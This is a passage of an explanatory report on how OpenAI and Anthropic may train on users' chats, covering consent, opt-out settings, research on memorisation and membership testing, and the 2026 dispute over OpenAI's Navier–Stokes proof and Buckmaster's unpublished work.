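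Both companies offer a simpler protection for a single conversation. OpenAI calls it Temporary Chat and Anthropic calls it Incognito, and neither company uses these chats to improve its models. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, and a temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if the user saves it.

The strictest terms go to organisations that negotiate them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company doesn't keep what a customer sends through the API. Anthropic requires even these customers to turn retention on before they can use certain models.

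### Anthropic's change in 2025

In an earlier privacy policy, Anthropic promised not to train on chats from personal accounts except in listed cases such as safety review. On 28 August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it, and would keep that data for five years instead of 30 days. The company said this would make harmful content easier to detect and help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning.

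Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window. They had until 8 October to decide, and after that they could not keep using Claude without choosing.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025) of Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms, described it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's wording gives some support to both descriptions. Anthropic writes on its help pages that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to", but in its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas compares version by version, it reserves the right to train "unless you opt out". The difference matters most for users who click through the window without reading it, because under the policy they count as willing.

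Still, Anthropic went back to its users before using their data in a new way, while the Arizona researchers never went back to the Havasupai. It also applied the rule only to new or resumed chats. Users who refused could keep using Claude, so they were under little pressure to agree. An OpenAI user who never opens the settings may never be asked to choose.

The new rule also covers resumed conversations. If a mathematician reopens a conversation from 2024 to ask one more question, Anthropic can include the entire exchange in its training data. She may think she is contributing only the new question, even though the conversation contains a month of her work.

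### Free accounts for academics

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July 2026, about six weeks before the dispute with Buckmaster. The company planned to start with 10,000 researchers and reach 100,000 during 2027. Within two weeks it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and it allocated the first places by lottery. On 16 November it raised the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis. Each grant gives a researcher and up to two collaborators free access to ChatGPT Plus, which is normally a paid personal plan.

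According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, faculty members and postdocs can apply if they have published in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science or engineering in the past three years, a requirement that excludes historians and philosophers. Doctoral students can't apply themselves, but a supervisor may be able to invite them as collaborators.

OpenAI's promise not to train by default covers the applications as well as the chats. The company may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine that usage data with public data, which could presumably include their publication records. It promises to publish only aggregate, de-identified findings. These terms are clearly better than those of an ordinary account for a researcher with an unpublished idea.

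OpenAI's default settings weaken one common defence of opt-out, that users provide training data in exchange for a cheap or free service. A chemist who pays for ChatGPT Plus contributes training data unless she opts out, while a colleague with a free academic seat contributes none unless he opts in. OpenAI evidently thinks it can protect researchers by default when it wants their business or goodwill.

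The protection applies only to the programme account, and a participant who also has a personal account could easily paste a draft into the wrong one. The free seats last for up to 12 months. If a researcher then goes back to a personal account, training is on by default unless she has switched it off. The programme is also small. Even 200,000 researchers would be only about 15% of the people who, by OpenAI's estimate, use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics every week.

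### Who reads the chats?

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published in September by the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to help improve ChatGPT. They read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. OpenAI said that it tries to remove personal information first, but admitted that sensitive details can get through. Contractors don't see usernames. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

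OpenAI had already disclosed this in general terms. Its help pages say that staff and outside contractors may read chats for several reasons, including model improvement, and ask users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Reviewers are not supposed to read chats for model improvement if the user has opted out. But when Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users realise that people read them, the answer was no. This is one worker's impression, though a plausible one.

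Removing a username gives researchers limited privacy, because a contractor who knows a small field might recognise whose draft it is from the notation and the problem. Nothing in Cox's report suggests that a reviewer has passed on a research idea, and OpenAI says that it limits and logs access. The risk is probably small for any one conversation, but it still matters if a researcher wrongly believed that only a machine would see the draft.

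On 9 and 10 September, some users of the discussion site Hacker News reported that they had turned training off in ChatGPT and later found it on again, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). One user had noted the date, and another found the setting on after resubscribing and updating the app. Other people, many of them in the European Union, said that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

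These reports rest entirely on the users' word, and people can misremember a setting, or change it in one account and check it in another. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but didn't explain the reports. Nobody has shown that OpenAI turned the settings back on deliberately, or that it trained on the chats of anyone who had opted out. A software fault would be enough to explain the reports. But users can't check whether their conversations went into training, so such a fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

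OpenAI offers two ways to opt out of training, a switch in the app and a request form in its privacy portal. The developer Edoardo Contente suggested that training might continue unless a user had used both. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false", and OpenAI's documentation supports him.

### Do users understand the terms?

The terms meet some of the usual conditions of informed consent well and others badly. Researchers lose nothing by refusing, so their agreement is about as voluntary as it could be. Disclosure is also better than critics often suggest. OpenAI's explanation of training is short and plain, and a careful reader could learn most of what is in the table above in half an hour.

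Hardly anyone will spend that half hour. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described a dilemma in which a privacy notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, while a complete one is too long to read. The label on ChatGPT's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", is short but omits the exceptions for feedback and Codex environments. An Anthropic user who wants the full rules has to read the privacy policy and several help pages. Anthropic's log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists seven changes to the policy between December 2024 and July 2026. Most were minor, but a user has to read them to find that out.

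Barocas and Nissenbaum also pointed out that when enough people agree to share their data, a company can learn a lot about those who refuse. This applies well to research. If eight of the ten specialists in a subfield leave training on, a model may pick up the field's unpublished tricks from them, and the other two gain little by opting out.

People's behaviour is hard to interpret. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, ahead of email and social media posts. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third their finances. Perhaps they didn't know what happens to their chats, or perhaps they knew and thought the help was worth it. The two groups would look the same in a company's records, because both left on the setting that allows training on their chats.

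Defaults make those records even less informative. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

An opt-out default can match what people want. In the experiment, most people were willing to donate once they had to decide, so opt-out came closer to their considered view than opt-in did. Researchers might feel the same way about training, but we don't know, and O'Neill's warning about inferring consent from silence applies to a setting they never changed. OpenAI could find out what its users want by asking each of them to choose, much as Anthropic did in 2025, with neither answer selected in advance.

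### Does "improving the model" include competing with the user?

Both companies tell users that training is meant to make their AI more capable. OpenAI says that users' content helps its models solve those users' problems and improves the models' general abilities. Anthropic told users that their content would help its models with reasoning.

Someone could argue that this settles the matter. A model that reasons better is better at proving theorems, and anyone with an account can use it, including the user's closest rival. A mathematician who leaves training on has accepted that other people will benefit. On this view, the company is just another user of its own model, and it would be odd if the people who built it were the only ones who couldn't use it on a famous problem.

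This argument is right about the public model. If an ordinary user's chats help improve ChatGPT and a competitor in another country then uses ChatGPT to finish a proof, the user got roughly what the label described. But OpenAI isn't quite like other users. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", running about 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. No outside mathematician could have used that model at any price, so at the time it was not an improvement "for everyone". OpenAI said that it had not looked at Buckmaster's or his collaborator's user data, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models.

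A similar dispute arose in online shopping. Independent traders sell goods through Amazon, which also sells goods itself. In 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using the traders' private sales data to guide its own competing business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it promised not to use the data in that way. The traders had knowingly given Amazon the data because they couldn't sell there otherwise, but they objected to Amazon using it to compete with them.

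The wording of the terms doesn't clearly help the companies. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lets it use personal data to "conduct research", and a lawyer might argue that proving a theorem is research. But the policy's examples are training Anthropic's models and studying AI-related topics such as AI's effects on society. A scientist reading them would be unlikely to expect the company to compete with her for a result in fluid dynamics.

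OpenAI's other public statements also suggested that it would not compete with researchers. When it launched the academic programme in July, OpenAI wrote that its strategy was not to choose which scientific problems deserve attention "or try to solve them all ourselves". Less than five weeks later, it began work on Navier–Stokes. Working on one problem didn't make the statement false, but a researcher who read it in July would reasonably have expected OpenAI to be a supplier rather than a rival.

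Users could not have refused to let OpenAI work on Navier–Stokes, because nobody owns an open problem. If OpenAI had used only published work, "competing with customers" would be a complaint about manners or market power rather than consent. The same applies to a participant in the academic programme who keeps the default settings. She may dislike the competition, but OpenAI doesn't train on her chats, so her data doesn't contribute to it.

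Consent becomes relevant when a company trains a model on users' private work and then uses that model on the same problem. O'Neill's point about organs and tissue applies here because people agree to an action under a description. A user who agrees that "my chats will help to improve a tool that I use" has not necessarily agreed that "my chats will help this company reach my result before I do", even if one training run makes both true.

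Training mixes millions of conversations, and the company may have no idea whose chats made a model better at a particular kind of argument. It can't ask permission for an effect it can't trace, so we shouldn't expect separate consent for every theorem. But this difficulty doesn't make the existing consent broader or the distinction impossible to apply. The company knows in advance that it may use its models on research problems, and it could say so in one sentence beside the switch.

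Some mathematicians would presumably leave the switch on after reading that sentence, and others would turn it off. If so, the information is material, as Golde's shares were to Moore, and leaving it out makes the consent incomplete.

### Researchers as capable adults

Many people have little sympathy for researchers who complain that their work is used to train AI. Professors read contracts, grant conditions and journal agreements as part of their job. The switch that turns off training is in the settings under "Data controls", and using it takes less than a minute. Newspapers regularly publish instructions, and plenty of users knew about the option and opted out. A mathematician who spends months on a proof could spend a minute protecting it, and it is slightly insulting to treat such a person as a victim who couldn't have known.

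Much of this is true. A researcher who saw the switch and left it on could not reasonably complain merely because a later model knows more about the subject. If she never looked, Miller and Wertheimer would ask whether the company explained itself fairly. Anthropic, which used a pop-up, has a better claim to have done so than a company whose setting is already on when the user first opens the menu.

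The main switch for opting out takes only a minute, but a careful user of both ChatGPT and Codex must also know about full environments, avoid the thumbs buttons, use the right account and, if reports that settings switch back are true, recheck them occasionally. Each step is easy, but one mistake can expose a draft. OpenAI could remove most of these steps for personal accounts by changing the default, as it already has for universities and businesses.

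A capable adult can also decide only about what she has been told. In the summer of 2026, a mathematician could not have learned from the settings, however carefully she read them, that OpenAI was about to spend millions of dollars on one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The training switch also doesn't cover credit, so leaving it on doesn't mean she agreed to give up credit.

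## Can an idea typed into a chat resurface in a later model?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic may use some chats to improve their models, but "improve" covers several very different procedures. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wondered what it means in practice. He asked whether an API key (a kind of password) from his chat could turn up in a stranger's answer, whether a competitor could learn his company's plans by asking, and whether, if ChatGPT helped him partly solve a famous problem, his work could help a later model solve it for someone else. An OpenAI employee once told him that the company works hard to prevent key leaks, which the employee called the "regurgitation" problem, but wouldn't explain how.

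Regurgitation means reproducing training text word for word, or nearly so. Computer scientists have studied it closely, partly because it is fairly easy to measure when they can compare a model's output with its training data. But a model can also reproduce ideas. If a later model has learned a mathematician's key lemma, it can state the lemma in different words, and a search for copied text will miss it.

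John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later left the company, ranked the possible uses of chats in a short public post. He said pretraining on users' own words was improper and carried a high risk of regurgitation. He saw a low risk in using people's prompts to train a small model on a large model's answers, and in turning people's work into practice tasks. But he warned that practice tasks can extract a customer's intellectual property, depending on how a company builds them. The table applies the same distinction to all the main uses.

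| What happens to the chat | What can survive | Chance of near-verbatim reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads it while answering | Everything in it | High, but only while the model has access |
| The company pretrains on its text | Wording, ideas and techniques | Low for a text seen once, higher for repeated text |
| A model trains on another model's answers to the user's prompts | Ideas that the answers restate | Low for the user's own words |
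| The company trains on ratings | Usually a general skill, sometimes whole answers | Very low or considerable, depending on the method |
| The company trains on the user's corrections | The substance of a correction | Low for the user's words, unmeasured for the substance |
| The company turns the work into practice tasks | The problem, and a technique that solves it | Low, with exceptions |

### When the model can read the chat

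A model can repeat a chat almost perfectly if software puts the chat into its input while it answers. It could use a mathematician's draft this way to answer a stranger only if the company gave it access to stored user chats. Buckmaster asked OpenAI about this and, according to Willison, was told that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster also asked about training, as did the mathematician Andreas Thom in an exchange that Notebookcheck describes. They were right to ask about it separately, because a model that can't look up users' chats can still have been trained on them.

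A more ordinary risk comes from the notes an assistant keeps about its user. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models 15 facts from a user's profile, had them write routine texts, and then tried to tell from each text whether a particular fact had been in the input. One fact, about four days' leave from work, appeared word for word. Another was never mentioned, but the researchers' statistical method could still detect it better than chance.

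If an assistant has notes on an unpublished project and then drafts a public grant summary, the summary might carry traces of the project. But a rival would need a deliberate statistical attack to detect them and would learn only whether a fact they had already guessed was in the notes, so they would be unlikely to recover a proof this way.

### When the chat joins the pretraining data

When a company pretrains on a chat, each sentence of a pasted draft makes the model slightly more likely to produce that sentence. Models memorise some of their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one person's contact details. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so those figures are out of date.

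*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measures how often models repeat training text when nobody is trying to make them. It counts runs of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, that appear in both a model's output and its training data. Comma, an open model trained on openly licensed text, produced such a run in 0.9% of answers to generic prompts and 2.1% of answers to more specific ones. The rate was 13.6% when the prompt was the start of a passage and 17.7% when there was no prompt. Another model, DFM, produced such runs in only 1.9% of its unprompted outputs.

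A rival who asks about the topic of someone's draft is in roughly the same position as the person with a specific prompt. The 2.1% figure overstates the risk to that draft because it counts a match with any document in the training data, and some matches are presumably standard phrases or licence notices. Someone who already had the draft's opening lines would have a better chance of getting the rest.

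Even a tiny rate can matter for a product with this many users. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, mentions a rate of 0.00012% that is disputed in court. If that were the share of answers containing copied text, it would mean about ten such answers a week among the 8.4 million advanced science messages OpenAI counted. The writer of a copied passage might never see those answers.

Repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more likely to reproduce examples that appeared often in the training data, such as several versions of the same reasoning problem. Successive drafts of a paper are also largely the same text, and Buckmaster said that he and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex for the whole project. Companies commonly remove duplicates before pretraining,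 which would help, but a draft with a rewritten introduction and a new lemma may not count as a duplicate.

### When a model trains on answers to users' prompts

Companies also train models on text that other models have written. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* outlines the usual method, called distillation, in which a strong model answers a large set of prompts and a weaker model then trains on the answers. Users' chats are an obvious source of prompts because they show what people really ask.

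In the simplest form of distillation, the weaker model learns to predict the stronger model's answer, not the user's prompt. A mathematician's own sentences are therefore unlikely to resurface, but her idea may be more likely to. Suppose she pastes in a lemma and asks for help with a gap in the proof. A good answer will restate the lemma, explain why it is useful and fill the gap. If the company trains the weaker model on that answer, it also trains the model on her idea.

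Distillation can also pass on what the strong model has memorised. Barbero and colleagues studied OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. They gave it only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model made up a question and answered it. They did this a million times and compared the results with the model's post-training examples.

One of the made-up questions asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example asked for the same value but had different wrong options. A standard character comparison scored the similarity of the two texts at 0.70 out of 1, well under the usual 0.9 threshold for memorisation, while a comparison by meaning scored it at 0.99. Across the whole experiment, character matching missed at least nine-tenths of what the comparison by meaning found. Research on regurgitation that relies on character matching may therefore understate how much content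 models keep.

Barbero and colleagues then trained a smaller model on about 930,000 of these made-up examples. It did about as well on most tests as a model trained on the originals, but was clearly worse at following instructions. The experiment worked because anyone running an open model controls its exact input. ChatGPT and Claude insert the markers automatically, so the same method doesn't directly work on them. Their owners, however, can still train one model on another's output.

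### Ratings and corrections

A thumbs-up can affect a model in at least two ways, and one leads to far more memorisation than the other. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) compared the two using Python programs they had generated for the purpose. They gave a trained model the beginning of a program and let it continue. They counted the program as memorised if the continuation differed from the original by no more than about a tenth and a control model that had never seen the program did not come as close.

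In plain fine-tuning, a model learns to predict a smaller set of texts word by word, much as in pretraining. A model fine-tuned this way memorised 17.6% of the programs. A second model practised and received scores from a reward model, a separate model that had learned from the same programs to score answers the way people rated them. The second model never had to predict the programs themselves, and it memorised 0.9% of them. Invented names hidden in file paths served as a stand-in for personal information. The fine-tuned model reproduced the paths half the time, and the model trained on scores never did.

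Some companies skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. This is simpler, but the models memorise much more. With one such method, two small Google models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs, but only 0.6% of the examples with the file paths. So if a company trains on feedback, the risk that a model will memorise a rated conversation depends on a technical choice that users aren't told about.

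Pappu and colleagues worked with code and mostly with a small model. When they repeated some of the tests with a larger model and with ordinary text, training on scores still led to very little memorisation.

Users also give feedback in the messages they write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of user messages, the person tried again with a correction or clarification, and after the fifth turn of a conversation the figure was 83%. Long research conversations probably contain many such messages.

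*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model directly on users' corrections. In its example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. The training program gives the same model the complaint along with the original question and recalculates how likely each word of the reply is. "YES" stays likely and the rest becomes less likely, so training discourages the extra words. The model is never trained to predict the complaint itself.

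Researchers trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 exchanges with a follow-up. The gains were modest. One model with 8 billion weights went from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A smaller model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. Little besides general skill seems to have carried over from the conversations, but the researchers didn't check whether anything specific a user wrote could come back.

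Jin and colleagues used corrections differently, and their method seems riskier for a researcher. The model rewrites its poor answer using what the user said, and is then trained to prefer the rewritten answer over the original. In a mathematics experiment where simulated users only pointed out which step was wrong, average accuracy across four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

A real mathematician often does more than point to an error. She might write that step 4 fails because the estimate blows up near the boundary, and that a different weight function fixes it. The rewritten answer would then contain her fix, and the model would train on that answer using a method closely related to the direct one that led to memorisation of nearly a fifth of Pappu's programs. Neither team measured how often a model retains the content of a correction this way. Of the uses of feedback described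 here, this one seems most likely to preserve a researcher's idea.

### Practice tasks built from users' work

Post-training on tasks with checkable answers, a form of reinforcement learning, needs a very large supply of tasks. Brown (2026), an AI researcher, recommends "mining tasks from traces", meaning that developers should build new tasks from records of what models did for their users.

Suppose a physicist uses a coding agent to repair a simulation that fails to conserve energy. A company with permission to train on the whole project could copy the files as they were before the repair and have a model attempt it thousands of times, checking each attempt with the physicist's own test of energy conservation. Schulman placed copying a user's coding environment and its history of changes at the invasive end of his range, and using explicit feedback to train a reward model at the benign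 end. Neither he nor Brown accused a particular company of building tasks from its users' projects without their knowledge.

The physicist's wording and code for the repair would hardly matter, because the model finds its own. The company gets the problem in a form that a computer can check, and learns that somebody thought it worth an afternoon's work. This can be valuable in mathematics, where the hard part of a proof is often finding an intermediate statement that is both true and useful. Once a mathematician has written that statement down, a strong model may be able to prove it. A company that used her lemma as a practice problem would have taken her best idea without copying any of her proof.

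The evidence on regurgitation mostly supports Schulman's view. When Pappu and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on their programs, it memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts even after 70 passes through the data. Barbero and colleagues found exceptions in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on publicly available mathematics questions. The model reproduced some of these questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials. For some questions, training had raised the probability of the exact text about a millionfold. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't train the model to predict the question. These exceptions are compatible with the low rate that Pappu and colleagues measured.

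According to Epoch AI, companies reuse successful attempts at these tasks as fine-tuning examples, and memorisation is much more common in fine-tuning. A model's solution to a user's problem can therefore become text that the next model learns to predict.

### Removing names and deleting chats

In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI could not rule out an influence from de-identified data. De-identification can miss personal details, as Cox reported, but even when it works perfectly, it can leave a mathematical idea untouched. If a mathematician writes "I'm Maria Rossi from Pisa, and here is a function that controls the pressure term", the software should remove her name and city, but it can leave in the function, which took her two years to find.

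Removing a researcher's name from her chats does not make a proof idea in them any less useful to a competitor. It also means that the company can no longer look up whether it trained on her chats, and she can no longer ask it to remove them.

A company that still has its training data can search it by content, for example for a function that controls the pressure term, without knowing who proposed the idea. Barbero and colleagues turned each of the 939,000 examples in OLMo 2's main post-training set into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and could then find the closest match to any new text with one calculation. De-identification makes tracing an idea harder, but it doesn't fully excuse a company for failing to do so.

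Deleting a chat keeps it out of later models if the user does it before the company copies the chat into its training data. Deleting it after training doesn't remove its effect on the model, which consists of tiny changes to a huge number of weights, mixed with the effects of all the other data. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the chat, which a company is unlikely to do for one user.

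Developers can also train a model further until it stops producing the unwanted text, but this may not remove the information. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cites several studies in which information stayed recoverable after a model had mostly stopped showing it, and cautions that low recovery proves neither that the information was deleted nor that it remains intact. Pappu and colleagues tested 319 programs that a model had memorised in fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on other data, the model still reproduced between 43% and 47% of them. The rest may have been lost, or the model may have needed a different prompt to reproduce them.

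A chat used to train one model can influence the next through distillation, in which a company trains a new model partly on an older model's answers. This can happen even if the company has deleted the chat and left it out of the new training data.

### What a membership test can show

A membership test is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It relies on models usually predicting a text slightly better after training on it. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the strongest tests use reference models, which the testers train themselves, some with the text and some without, to see how much difference the text makes.

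A strong test of whether a text was used to train a model takes a lot of computing, and until recently nobody had run one properly for large-scale pretraining. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well such a test can work. Their score is the probability that the test ranks a random used text above a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under normal training conditions, with each text seen once, the score never reached 0.7. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553.

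Hayes and colleagues then trained one small model on half as much text and showed it everything twice. The score rose from 0.620 to 0.744, which again suggests that repetition matters a great deal. Commercial models are far larger than any they tested, and the results showed no simple trend with size, so the figures for ChatGPT or Claude could be higher or lower.

Tests of whether a text was used in training work better on fine-tuned models, which are trained more intensively on a small set of texts. They still miss most of those texts when few false alarms are allowed. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best test caught 19.8% of used texts on one dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones. The next best caught 9.4%. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that two tests on a fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights caught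 12.2% and 6.6% at the same false alarm rate.

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 10% chance that a company trained on her draft, and a test flags 30% of used texts and 1% of unused ones. Among 1,000 drafts like hers, the company would have used 100, and the test would flag 30 of those along with 9 of the 900 unused drafts. Since 30 of the 39 flagged drafts were used, a positive result raises the probability from 10% to about 77%. If the test caught only 5% of used texts, it would flag 5 used drafts and the same 9 unused ones, and a positive result would raise the probability to only about 36%.

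The answer also depends heavily on how likely the use was before the test. The table gives the probability of use after a positive result, assuming a 1% false alarm rate throughout.

| Share of used texts that the test catches | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 23% |
| 19.8% | 69% | 17% |
| 12.2% | 58% | 11% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |

A starting probability of 10% might suit someone who left training on in a personal account. For someone who opted out and kept to the settings, even 1% may be too high, and a positive result would more likely be a false alarm than evidence of a broken promise. A negative result hardly helps anybody, because the 30% test misses 70 of the 100 used drafts, so the probability falls only from 10% to about 7%.

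Dates can sometimes settle whether a model learned from a chat when statistics can't, because a model can't have learned from a chat written after its training ended. This is presumably why OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced the system. The collaboration had lasted almost a year, so the statement doesn't cover the earlier months.

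A membership test has a more basic limitation for ideas because it tests a particular text. If the company trained on an assistant's answer that restated the mathematician's lemma, a test on her draft could correctly come out negative even though the lemma was in the training data. A positive result would show that the company used her draft, but not that the draft contributed to any later proof. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test could detect a text and how easily they could extract it from the model.

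To test this directly, the company would train the model with the chats and again without them, following the logic Pappu and colleagues used for code, and see whether only the model trained with them found the proof. It would have to repeat this several times because finding a hard proof depends partly on luck. No company will do that for every disputed theorem, since OpenAI's attempt on Navier–Stokes alone cost millions of dollars, not counting any retraining.

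A smaller version would be affordable. Researchers could write a few hundred new lemmas, plant half of them in artificial chats, train a small model on those chats by each of the methods above, and then test it on problems that are much easier to solve with the lemmas. None of the experiments described here did this. They measured how well programs, exam questions and runs of words survived training, so any figure for ideas is still a guess.

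## What happened in the 2026 disputes over mathematicians' private chats?

In 2026, two mathematicians asked OpenAI whether unpublished ideas from their chats had helped its AI solve famous problems. Andreas Thom of the Technical University of Dresden asked in August, after OpenAI announced a result in group theory. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University asked in September about the Navier–Stokes problem, which he had been working on with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic. Most people heard of Thom's question only after Buckmaster's made headlines. Neither has claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his work.

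### A result that few people knew about

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for any of four versions of an answer (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). Versions A and B require a proof that flows always stay smooth, while C and D require an example of a blowup, which may include a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid.

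Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent years constructing blowups with an outside force. According to Quanta Magazine, their strategy was radically different from that of most mathematicians. But their forces were rough, and the prize requires a smooth one. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent almost a year trying to close that gap with help from Claude and Codex. They worked together privately, without their employers, and Buckmaster paid for his tools from his research funds.

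Buckmaster and his collaborator made slow progress until 15 August, when they found a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). A week later they had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify mathematics. But an AI had written the proof, and Buckmaster found it horrendous to read. They wanted to publish a version that people could follow, so they spent the following weeks rewriting it. Almost nobody else had seen the result, which was a major one.

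OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. According to its announcement of its proof, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the Clay Institute's list of seven. They set the new model to work on all the open problems on the list and gave versions A to D of Navier–Stokes to different groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved the unforced Euler question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. It establishes versions C and D by showing blowup with a smooth force.

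The two sides were already in contact by then. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says Alpöge wrote to an OpenAI employee, unprompted, on Wednesday 2 September. Buckmaster says he wrote to an OpenAI mathematician the next day because rumours about his work were spreading. He said that he and Alpöge would soon post results, but did not name the problem. The mathematician replied the same day that more details would help them avoid competing, and Buckmaster suggested talking the following week.

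### The calls on 6 September

On Sunday 6 September, Buckmaster spoke twice with Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. Buckmaster says OpenAI made two offers. In one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the other, Buckmaster would publish the Euler result and then write a paper, without Alpöge, that presented the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledged that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Buckmaster turned down both offers.

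Bubeck gave his side on X two days later, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports it alongside Buckmaster's. Bubeck says he never asked anyone to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he suggested Buckmaster as lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also says that the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on Euler, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him and added that OpenAI had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they get the prize.

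The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggested. Both describe a paper about OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck agrees that Alpöge's employer was the obstacle. The important question is whether the proof drew on the pair's work. If it didn't, OpenAI was offering an outsider lead authorship of its own result, which was generous but rather odd. If it did, OpenAI was offering one of two collaborators credit that belonged to both. Neither Buckmaster nor Bubeck could have known which was true during the calls, because Buckmaster hadn't seen OpenAI's proof and Bubeck hadn't seen the pair's.

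Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result the way it proposed. Bubeck answered, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster understood this as a threat. Bubeck says he was asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations, that he took the remark back at once, and that he deeply regrets it. No independent body has tested either account.

Late on Monday 7 September, Buckmaster published the papers with a four-page statement about the calls. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything". OpenAI published its proof on Tuesday evening.

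### What OpenAI denied

Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked on the calls whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions. OpenAI answered publicly in several parts over the next few weeks.

| How the pair's work could have reached OpenAI's proof | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Staff read their chats | No |
| The agents looked up their chats while working | No |
| The model trained on their recent Codex work | Impossible |
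| The model trained on their earlier Codex work | Unlikely, but it could not rule this out for de-identified data |
| Somebody told OpenAI what they were doing | It heard rumours of solved problems, but saw none of the pair's work |

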